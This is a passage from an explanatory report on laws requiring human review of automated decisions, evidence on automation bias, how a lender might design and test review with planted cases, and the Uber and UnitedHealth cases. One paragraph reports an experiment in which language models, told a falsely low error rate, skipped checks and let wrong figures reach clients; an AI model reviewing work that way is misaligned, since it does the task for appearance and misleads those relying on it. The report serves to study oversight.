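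Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the AI for that purpose, though its chief AI officer can grant a waiver. Stopping use is in one respect a stronger remedy than a fine, because it ends the harm, but the agency itself judges whether it complies.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments, is more precise about when a human must act. A department that wants to use software to make or support an administrative decision first completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and its effects. The score determines one of four levels:

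| Level | Share of maximum score | Likely effects of the decision | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | As for Level I |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A human must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | As for Level III |

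This design reserves human time for decisions where a mistake does the most harm. A federal department with the lender's 3,000 refusals a month would need ten full-time officers at Level III and none at Level II. The boundary between the levels, a score of 50 percent, therefore matters a great deal, and a department can lower its score enough to cross it. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the available points for mitigation, through measures such as consultation and checks on data quality, has 15 percent deducted from its impact score. A system with a score of 55 percent then drops to Level II, which does not require a human decision. The measures may well reduce the number of errors, but they do not make the remaining errors less serious for the people affected.

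The directive carries no fines. The Treasury Board, which issues it, can take administrative measures against a department, and the affected person can ask a court to review the decision.

The directive does not cover private companies. Since September 2023, however, Quebec's private-sector privacy law has covered decisions based exclusively on automated processing. A company must tell the person that software made the decision by the time it communicates that decision. On request, it must disclose the personal information used and the main factors behind the decision. It must also let the person present observations to a staff member able to review the decision. Administrative penalties can reach C$10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

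### China, South Korea and Brazil

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their interests, and refuse such a decision if it was made solely by automated means. The article does not specify who must then make the decision or what powers they must have. Serious breaches of the law can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover.

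South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lists loan screening among its "high-impact" uses. Businesses must arrange for people to manage and supervise such systems. This is closer to overseeing a whole system than to reviewing individual decisions, and the Act leaves the detail to secondary rules. The maximum fine for failures such as ignoring a corrective order is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

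In Brazil, Article 20 of the General Data Protection Law lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, expressly including decisions about their credit profiles. The original 2018 text required a natural person to carry out the review. The government removed that requirement, Congress tried to restore it in 2019, and the president vetoed the change. Read literally, the article would allow a lender to answer a request by running the application through the software again, which would give the same result.

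### The regimes side by side

The GDPR is included as a baseline.

| Regime | What triggers the duty | When a human must act | What that human must be able to do | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision, unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, on request | Consider the relevant data and change the decision | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
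| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Software makes such a decision without meaningful human involvement | On request, after the decision | Reconsider and change the decision | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| California | Software makes a significant decision without qualifying human involvement | After an opt-out, or on appeal | On appeal, overturn the decision | Up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional, before inflation adjustments |
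| Colorado | Output materially influences a consequential decision, even if a human makes it | On request after an adverse outcome, if commercially reasonable | Examine primary evidence; approve, modify or override | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| US federal agencies | Output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | During use, and on appeal when appropriate | Oversee and intervene | Agency must stop the use |
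| Canada, federal departments | Software makes or supports an administrative decision | Before the decision at Levels III and IV | Make the final decision | Administrative measures |
| Quebec, private companies | Decision rests exclusively on automated processing | On request | Hear observations and review the decision | Up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| China | Automated decision has a major effect on a person's interests | When the person refuses a solely automated decision | Not specified | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
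| South Korea | High-impact AI, including loan screening | During use | Manage and supervise the system | Up to 30 million won |
| Brazil | Solely automated decision affects a person's interests | No express requirement | Not specified | Up to 2% of revenue in Brazil, at most 50 million reais per infringement |

### What the lender would have to change

In the UK, the lender could drop its written case for why automation is necessary. It would need a refusal letter that tells applicants how to reach a loan officer, and an officer with access to evidence that the system did not use. If one refused applicant in ten asked for a review, the reviews would occupy one full-time officer. But if wrongly refused applicants were no more likely to ask than the others, only 15 of the 150 would ask, no more than a random sample of the same size would include. Applicants who know their income is sufficient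 may ask more often, but only if the letter gives them some idea of what went wrong.

Colorado would require more preparation. The lender would have to disclose its use of the software before it decides and, within 30 days of a refusal, send the applicant a plain-language account of the software's role. It can combine this account with the notice that federal credit law already requires, if the result satisfies both laws. It would also have to keep records for at least three years and give applicants a way to correct their income data. It could try to decline reviews as commercially unreasonable, but half an hour of an officer's time is little compared with the harm of a wrongly refused loan. The software company must tell the lender the system's known limitations and provide instructions for human review.

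Canada's federal directive would not affect the lender, but a branch in Quebec would have to tell applicants that software made the decision and be ready to list the data and main factors behind each refusal. It would also have to name a loan officer who can hear objections. If an officer genuinely decided each case before the refusal went out, these duties and the UK safeguards would no longer apply, but Colorado's duties still would.

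A lender operating in Colorado, the UK and Quebec could simplify compliance by training every reviewer to Colorado's definition. It would then have to offer that review to every refused applicant in the UK and Quebec who asks, since neither law lets it decline because of cost.

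## Designing human review of single decisions

Loan officers may confirm almost every wrong refusal even if their lender has trained them to Colorado's standard and given them authority to reverse any refusal. How well review protects applicants depends on the *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The rules in the EU, the UK, Colorado and Canada set no minimum catch rate, so the lender has to choose a target, design the review to reach it, and check that it does.

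### How well people correct a machine

Ben Green doubts that people can review algorithmic decisions effectively. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he collected 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. All 41 rely on a person to recognise a bad output and replace it with a better one.

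Green argues that most research contradicts that assumption. People defer to wrong recommendations and override sound ones. London police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often reject an algorithm's advice to release a defendant and detain the person instead, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green also argues that when everybody assumes a human will catch the errors, agencies adopt flawed systems more readily and vendors escape blame for them.

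*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell even among the most experienced readers, from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Among the least experienced, it fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The researchers simulated the suggestions and chose how often they were wrong, so these figures don't predict the size of the drop in a clinic.

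By coincidence, the figure of 45.5 percent also comes up in a different experiment, which *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites as evidence that oversight under the AI Act can fail. In this randomised crossover study of 40 clinicians, automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors made with AI help. The figure is misleading on its own, because the AI helped a great deal. Each clinician diagnosed torn knee ligaments on 200 MRI scans twice, once with the AI and once without, two weeks apart. Average accuracy was 87.2 percent without the AI and 96.4 percent with it. Of the 8,000 assisted diagnoses, 290 were wrong, and in 132 of those (the 45.5 percent) the clinician was right without the AI but followed its wrong answer when using it. In another 833 assisted diagnoses, the AI corrected a mistake the clinician made without it. The clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that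 the AI had misled them, so a lender will learn little by asking its officers whether the score influences them.

Reviewers can also absorb a system's bias even when they distrust it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Some decided alone, while others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

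Despite the warning, participants followed the two systems equally often. Those who decided alone had favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. Yet even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, not automation bias. These results suggest that someone reviewing one case at a time is badly placed to stop discrimination, because it shows up in the pattern of many decisions and seldom in one file.

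Other recent results are more encouraging. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. The models put more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university used no cut-off score. The result is evidence that the officers judged independently of the score, but it does not show that they judged accurately, because nobody can say which admissions were correct. Officers who ignored the score entirely would have produced the same result.

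Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, comes closer to a test of accuracy, and Green acknowledges it as an exception. Lee and colleagues recount that staff there were less likely to follow the risk score when it misestimated the risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval.

Review helped most clearly in an experiment on debt cases. When a defendant does not respond to a claim, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff must first check more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that makes a recommendation on each requirement and links it to highlighted passages in the case file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 real cases each, with or without the assistant. Students who had it were 6.0 percent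 more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster. They spotted 17 of 18 inflated claims, compared with 11 of 18 for students without it. They followed some of the assistant's wrong recommendations but corrected most of the wrong ones.

The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a particular fact, such as the date of the last payment. That may explain much of the disagreement with Green, whose more pessimistic examples mostly concern predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge has little to check such a prediction against, whereas a loan officer who suspects a missing salary can look at the payslips. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, is consistent with this. In one study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, perhaps because they were better at picking out relevant information that the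 algorithm did not have.

The lender should ask its officers whether the data behind a refusal are correct and complete, and whether the credit policy then allows the loan. It should not ask them to predict for themselves whether the applicant will repay, because the software probably does that better.

### Which refusals go to a person

A loan officer has 150 working hours a month, about 120 of them available for files after training, meetings and illness. If every refusal goes to a person, six reviewers can spend 14.4 minutes on each of the 3,000 files, while one reviewer can spend only 2.4.

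The Los Angeles court gives a rough idea of how much that difference matters. Its research attorneys spend about four minutes on a default judgment request, while the assistants whom Worledge and colleagues trained to audit the same kind of case took 14.1 minutes. In a random sample of 92 requests, all of which the court had granted, the auditors found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. Six is too few for a reliable catch rate, and checking a debt claim differs from checking a refusal, but these results give little reason to expect much from a 2.4-minute review.

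Reviewers also dislike this kind of work, which affects how well they do it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They thought it was better to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades.

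The lender could do the same. Suppose that reviewers who have 14.4 minutes for each file catch 40 percent of the wrong refusals. One reviewer can then read 500 files a month. A random 500 would include 25 wrong refusals, and the reviewer would correct ten. If a selection rule instead found 500 files containing half of all the wrong refusals, or 75, the reviewer would correct 30. That is half as many as six reviewers would correct by reading every file. In the EU, the 2,500 refusals that nobody reads would still be solely automated, so they would need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR.

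The usual selection rule sends uncertain cases to a person. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement matters most in ambiguous applications. The knee-scan experiment supports this, because for a middle range of the AI's outputs, clinicians were less accurate with its help than without it. The rule saves more work when the system's confidence tracks its mistakes more closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its cases and the other 29.6 percent. Buyers should therefore ask what share of cases needs human review to reach a given reliability, as well as how accurate the system is.

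But selecting files by uncertainty alone would miss the applicant with two jobs, because the system counts only half her income and refuses her with high confidence. The lender also needs a rule that flags conflicts between declared and recorded data, and a random sample to find faults that nobody has thought of. If the reviewer used 100 of the 500 places for random files from outside the selection, about three of them would be wrong refusals. The random sample would correct few decisions, but without it the lender would never learn which errors its rule misses.

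A lender may want to exempt some group from human review altogether, such as applicants whose declared debts already exceed the policy limit. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, gives a rule of thumb for the number of error-free audits needed, which is three divided by the highest acceptable error rate. If the lender can tolerate one wrong refusal in 100, it needs about 300 careful audits in that group with no errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, 300 audits would find no errors only about one time in twenty.

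### Whether the decision waits

Green objects that review after a decision depends on people asking for it once the harm is done. The lender can avoid this by sending approvals immediately and holding only the refusals for review. This delays the answer for the 2,850 people it rightly refuses, who might otherwise have looked elsewhere sooner.

Some decisions cannot wait for human review. A bank that suspects card fraud has to block the payment first and have somebody review it within hours. That is tolerable because a block is easy to lift. Stopping a family's benefits before review is different, because rent falls due in the meantime.

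Waiting also creates a queue, and six reviewers spending 14.4 minutes on each file have no spare time. If one is away for a week, about 115 files go unread. Managers will then be tempted to shorten the reviews or send letters without review, and the software may do either automatically. In the experiment by Worledge and colleagues, the website marked unfinished requirements as satisfied after ten minutes, which favoured the creditor. That was reasonable in an experiment, but in a live system the lender should hold unread files and have the system supervisor alerted when the oldest is more than, say, three days old.

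### What the reviewer sees, and when

A reviewer who has an explanation of the score still needs the payslips and the applicant's own statement. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 percent. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9 percent, but the improvement was not statistically significant. An explanation can also make a wrong output more persuasive. The Los Angeles assistant was designed with that risk in mind, and each recommendation included the passage from the file that a student needed to check it.

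Explanations are still useful for communicating with customers and regulators, though the lender should not count them as a check on errors. An officer needs to know the main reasons for a refusal in order to write the applicant a decent letter. An official of the European Banking Authority also wants human bankers always to be able to tell customers and regulators how the bank uses AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026).

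Reviewers should also know how often the system is wrong. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, language models reviewed drafts, 30 percent of which contained an error. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the models looked something up in all 40 reviews. When it gave the rate as 3 percent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none under the true rate. The size of the effect may not carry over to people, but the incentive is the same. For example, a loan officer told by the vendor that the product is "99 percent accurate" has little reason to check an applicant's payslips.

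An officer who sees the score first may look only for reasons to agree with it. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted reviewers to form a view uninfluenced by the output, which in practice means recording their own judgement before they see it. None of the experiments above tested that order directly, so the case for it rests on inference. The nearest evidence is a simulation by the knee-scan researchers, who estimated that withholding the AI's diagnosis in the range where it misled clinicians more often than it corrected them would cut automation bias by 41.7 percent.

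At the lender, hiding the score would achieve nothing by itself, because if the officers receive only refusals, they know the system's answer as soon as a file appears. The lender would also have to send them applications that the system approved. Adding 300 of these to the 3,000 refusals reduces the time per file from 14.4 to 13.1 minutes, but the officers then have to work out the answer themselves, and the lender finds some of its wrong approvals before the borrowers fall into arrears.

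Recording both judgements also lets the lender see how often an officer defers to the system. If an officer's first view differs from the system's answer in 200 files and the officer switches to that answer in 190 of them, the lender can check whether the evidence justified the changes.

### What it costs to disagree

Many review screens let an officer agree with one click but demand a written justification for an override. If the justification takes ten minutes, an officer who has 14.4 minutes per file loses most of the next file's time with each override, and under a daily target will soon learn to agree. The lender can remove this difference by asking for a short reason whether the officer agrees or overrides, such as which document decided the case. At one minute per file, this takes 50 of the six reviewers' 720 hours.

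Requiring reviewers to give a reason for each override is worthwhile because discretion can do harm. Lee and colleagues describe a bail reform in Kentucky that used a risk score to set a default recommendation. Judges overrode it in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention. Noticing such a pattern requires comparing overrides across groups, and the stated reasons help to show whether it has a legitimate explanation.

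Requiring approval before an override takes effect is harder to justify. It need not stop reviewers from correcting errors, since the Allegheny staff corrected wrong scores despite this requirement. But because it applies only to overrides, it does not catch wrong refusals that the first officer missed. When reversals are easy to undo or small in value, the lender would do better to let them take effect and check a sample later. A very large loan might deserve a second signature whether or not the officer agrees with the system.

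The form matters less than the officer's position in the firm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among its oversight principles that overriding a decision should not harm the careers of staff who work under a throughput target. In an opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that companies' systems penalise the person who overrides. This is only opinion, but it matches the pressure on advisers in the Polish job centres.

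Professionals may hold back even without such pressure. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 people, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The lender can provide this guidance in a written rule, which officers can follow without having to be brave. The rule could require them to reverse a refusal if documented income differs from recorded income and the policy would allow the loan at the documented figure.

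Faas and colleagues build on the work of Sterz and colleagues, who hold that an overseer needs four things to be effective: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. Good software can provide much of the power and knowledge, but fatigue and motivation depend on working hours, targets and how the organization has treated reviewers who disagreed.

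### Why the override rate is a poor measure

An organisation can calculate its override rate from its own log, but the rate is a poor measure of whether review works. Suppose the lender's six reviewers catch 40 percent of the 150 wrong refusals and mistakenly reverse 2 percent of the 2,850 right ones. They reverse 60 wrong refusals and 57 right ones, or 117 in all. If they instead reversed 117 refusals chosen at random, the override rate would be the same, but only about six of those refusals would be wrong, since 5 percent of all refusals are.

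| | Careful reviewers | Random reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals reversed | 60 | about 6 |
| Right refusals reversed | 57 | about 111 |
| Override rate | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Catch rate | 40% | about 4% |
| Wrong refusals left standing | 90 | about 144 |

A regulator who saw only the override rate could not tell these two lenders apart. Even among the careful reviewers, nearly half of reversals grant loans that should have been refused under the policy. Correct refusals far outnumber wrong ones, so a small error rate in reviewing them produces almost as many reversals as the wrong refusals do.

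A very low override rate is informative if one knows roughly how often the system errs. At the lender, a rate of 1 percent would mean 30 reversals. Even if all 30 were correct, 120 of the 150 wrong refusals would stand, so the catch rate could not exceed 20 percent. In Poland's profiling of unemployed people, advisers reportedly changed fewer than 1 percent of the categories that the algorithm assigned. The same calculation there would require the share of people placed in the wrong category. But it is more plausible that the advisers agreed because they lacked time and training than that the algorithm was right 99 times in 100.

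A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. In one trial reported in *Man and machine*, judges departed from a pretrial risk tool's recommendations in 30 percent of cases. Whether that is good depends on which recommendations they rejected. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Setting reviewers a target for overrides would therefore be a mistake, because they could meet it by reversing decisions at random.

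### Measuring the catch rate with planted cases

To calculate a catch rate, the lender must know which refusals were wrong. An expert could re-examine ordinary files, but finding 50 wrong refusals would mean going through about 1,000 files, which takes 500 hours at half an hour each. It takes less work to plant wrong refusals in the queue and count how many the reviewers correct. Fifty planted files take 12 hours of review time, plus the work of preparing them.

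The lender can prepare test cases from old refusals it later found to be wrong, or from sound applications with one salary removed from the recorded income. It should change names and other details so that officers don't recognise the cases, and make sure no letter goes out. Officers should know that the queue contains test cases, but not which ones.

Suppose the reviewers correct 20 of the 50, an estimated catch rate of 40 percent. The standard error is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50, or 0.069, and the 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, just under 14 percentage points. The true catch rate is therefore probably between 26 and 54 percent, which means the reviewers are catching roughly 40 to 80 of the 150 real wrong refusals.

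That is precise enough to expose nominal review, since officers who reversed files at random would correct about two of the 50. But it can't show modest progress, because a rise from 20 to 27 after a training course could still be due to chance. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases, so the lender might combine four months of results and report 40 percent, give or take seven points. The lender should not rank individual officers, because each would see only about eight planted files a month.

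A perfect score on a small test warrants the same caution. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), AI auditors found all 12 planted defects in the audits they completed, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate ran from 75.8 to 100 percent.

A larger danger than chance is that the planted cases are too easy. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of graded severity in scientific papers and found that almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. A lender could therefore get nearly any catch rate it liked by adjusting the difficulty of its planted cases. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), which tested 20 people with eight planted defects, distinguishes defects visible in the text from those that a person can find only by checking a claim against its evidence.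 A missing salary is of the second kind, because the officer can't spot it on the score sheet without opening the payslips. The planted errors should resemble those that audits and complaints have found, in roughly the same proportions.

Planting errors also affects the performance it is meant to measure, because people tend to search better when there is more to find. The distortion is small here, since 50 planted errors raise the share of wrong refusals in the queue from 5 to 6.6 percent. It would be serious for a very accurate system with only 15 real errors a month, where 50 planted ones would more than quadruple the total.

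Reviewers most need testing when the system they review is accurate. AHRQ, a US health agency, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI model is rarely wrong, and then miss the few errors it makes. Bauer adds that nobody else can see this decline, because the output looks the same whether or not the reviewer could still have corrected it. An inspector can confirm that a lender appointed and trained a reviewer, but can only tell whether the reviewer still notices errors by seeing how they handle a case the system got wrong.

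An officer who reversed every refusal would have a catch rate of 100 percent, so the lender must also track how many correct refusals its officers reverse. It can do this by having a second person re-examine the month's 117 reversals, which takes 28 hours at 14.4 minutes each. Officers should see the results of both checks. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using known-wrong cases for training as well.

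### Case review or accountability for the whole process

Financial regulators have begun to question whether checking single outputs is the right control. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, think retaining overall accountability is more important. On this view, a bank should answer for the results of the whole process, regardless of how many people review individual decisions.

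At roundtables in late 2025, several firms told the Bank of England (2026) that risk management should put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes, partly because it is harder to keep a human in the loop when AI agents act by themselves. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of that advisory group also proposed more war games, exercises in which a firm works through how its system might fail. These are the views of firms that would save money on reviewers, and the minutes state that they do not indicate future policy. Walter (2023), who does not share that interest, took a similar position in a policy brief on the AI Act, arguing that human overseers should be used only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

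The GDPR gives each person safeguards of their own, so the woman with two jobs is entitled to them even if the other 2,999 decisions were acceptable. A bank supervisor may be satisfied if wrong refusals stay below some tolerable level, but the bank cannot replace those safeguards with a good monthly average.

Accountability for the process is the better way to reduce errors, though. The six reviewers spend 720 hours a month correcting 60 wrong refusals, or 12 hours for each, and still leave 90 people wrongly refused every month. If the faulty data feed causes all 150 errors, repairing it ends them. The reviewers help most by revealing the fault. They reverse about 14 refusals a week, and 14 files with the same missing salary should be enough for a system supervisor to suspect the feed, if somebody compares them.

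If a repair left 15 wrong refusals a month and the catch rate stayed at 40 percent, six reviewers would correct six of them, and each correction would take 120 hours of review. The lender could then reasonably keep one reviewer for selected, random and planted files, provided that an Article 22 exception covers the rest, and use the other 600 hours for monitoring the system and for applicants who ask for a review.

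## Absent or nominal review at Uber and UnitedHealth

Without such an exception, a company that leaves decisions to software can face a large fine. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824.99 million because its software had cut drivers off from their work with no human involved. The American insurer UnitedHealth says that physicians make its coverage decisions, but case managers at one of its subsidiaries reportedly worked to a target that left them almost no room to disagree with an algorithm. The findings against Uber come from a regulator and a court, though Uber has appealed against the fine. The evidence about UnitedHealth comes mostly from journalists, former employees and a lawsuit.

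### Uber: drivers whom software cut off

A driver with a deactivated account earns nothing through Uber, an effect serious enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. Article 13 requires the company to tell drivers that it makes such automated decisions and to explain the logic involved.

The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group, La Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch data protection authority (AP) led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

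The AP looked at deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked how drivers behaved on the road and how customers rated them. It temporarily blocked accounts for suspected fraud, such as taking a needless detour or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Low ratings also led to a temporary block and, if they persisted, a permanent one. The European Data Protection Board's official English summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, lists all of these as fully automated decisions. CNIL explains that no human took part in them and that they significantly affected drivers, who could not earn even during a temporary block.

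Uber has little need to stop a driver over a needless detour as fast as a bank blocks a suspicious card payment, because the detour costs one passenger a few euros. It has no such need with ratings, which build up over many trips and leave plenty of time for someone to read the file. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at these decisions first, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Letting drivers object afterwards does not meet that demand.

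The second ground for the fine was that Uber did not tell drivers enough about its automated decisions. *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, an analysis by the compliance vendor Kaamel, cites an MLex news report that the reasons Uber gave were too limited for drivers to understand or challenge a deactivation. Kaamel also notes that the AP's announcement does not mention whether Uber relied on any of the exceptions in Article 22. The full decision should show whether it did, but neither side had published it when The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* appeared in August.

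Uber disputes both the facts and the amount. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. But DutchNews reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) that Uber says it *no longer* deactivates accounts permanently through software alone, which would imply that it once did. The difference may come from a journalist's paraphrase. If the case depends on this point, Uber will need records showing who decided each permanent deactivation, and when.

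Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one of the five years and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total. It based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, about €44.5 billion. The fine is 1.85 percent of that turnover, less than half the legal maximum of 4 percent. The courts may still reduce or annul it. The AP says Uber has stopped the violations.

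### What the judges found in Kraków

Uber's defence that people review permanent deactivations for fraud has failed once in court, although the Amsterdam District Court accepted it. Four drivers had lost their accounts over alleged fraud and wanted to know why. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber replied that its software only detected possible fraud, using dozens of rules, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the decision. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that the judges relied on Uber's explanation that a specialised team investigated each signal and that two employees had to agree before they deactivated an account.

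On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the work of its reviewers in Kraków was much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The reviewers had not spoken to the drivers, and the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a blocked driver and took the conversation into account. Uber had also not made clear how well qualified the reviewers were, according to the trade news site TaxiPoint. BDK Advokati explain that the fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before it decided, which made real human involvement plausible in his case.

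The court found that Uber could not prove the Kraków team had done anything that mattered. It did not find that the team had never opened a file, but for a company with no records the result is the same.

The value of a second signature depends on how independent the reviewers are. Suppose two of the lender's loan officers must agree before a refusal goes out, and each catches 40 percent of the wrong ones. If they work independently, both miss 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6), so together they catch 64 percent. If they read the same score sheet and overlook the same missing salaries, the second officer catches no errors that the first one missed.

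Whether the drivers got the information they requested depended on how the court viewed the reviewers, because it held that the GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic applies only to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which has granted such a request even though the decision was not fully automated. The Amsterdam reading gives companies a reason to have a human sign every decision, since anyone who believes the signature reflects real human review will not demand an explanation.

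The three drivers who won were entitled to learn which factors the decision took into account and how much weight each carried overall. Uber objected that this would expose trade secrets, but the court ruled that they might justify withholding some details, not everything. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*, the District Court found in October 2023 that Uber had still not complied for two of the drivers, from the UK and Portugal, and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance.

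### UnitedHealth: the predicted discharge date

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many of them receive it through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. These plans must cover what Medicare would cover, including up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay for patients who need skilled nursing or therapy every day. Federal rules require a physician or another suitably qualified professional to review the case before a plan refuses such care as medically unnecessary.

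NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages care after hospital stays for several insurers. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a new patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of about six million earlier patients. It estimates how much therapy the patient will need and when they can go home. The estimate is useful for planning, because a family may need two weeks to fit handrails or find a carer. But it is based on how long similar patients stayed, so it cannot establish that this patient has recovered.

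Frances Walter's case shows what can happen when an insurer treats the algorithm's estimate as a deadline. *Denied by AI*, a 2023 investigation by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, reported that Walter was 85, had a shattered shoulder and was allergic to pain medicine. In 2019 the algorithm estimated that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes showed that she was in severe pain and could not dress herself, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. She spent her savings on care and had to enrol in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative" and ruled that it owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

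The finding in that ruling was not against UnitedHealth. Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, a Wisconsin company that used NaviHealth's services, and UnitedHealth did not yet own NaviHealth. Her case is evidence of how an insurer can misuse the tool.

#### A target of 1 percent

Case managers at UnitedHealth's NaviHealth, many of them nurses and therapists, followed patients through rehabilitation and discussed their discharge with the nursing homes. In November 2023 Ross and Herman reported, citing internal documents and former employees, that supervisors told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the algorithm's estimate, and later within 1 percent. Former employees said that case managers who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

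For an estimate like Walter's, 3 percent is half a day and 1 percent is four hours. No clinician can forecast recovery from a broken shoulder that closely. The margin is still small when averaged over many patients. If a case manager has 20 patients with an estimated stay of 17 days each, the total is 340 days and the 1 percent margin is 3.4 days. A single patient who needs another week uses up twice that margin, unless someone else leaves early.

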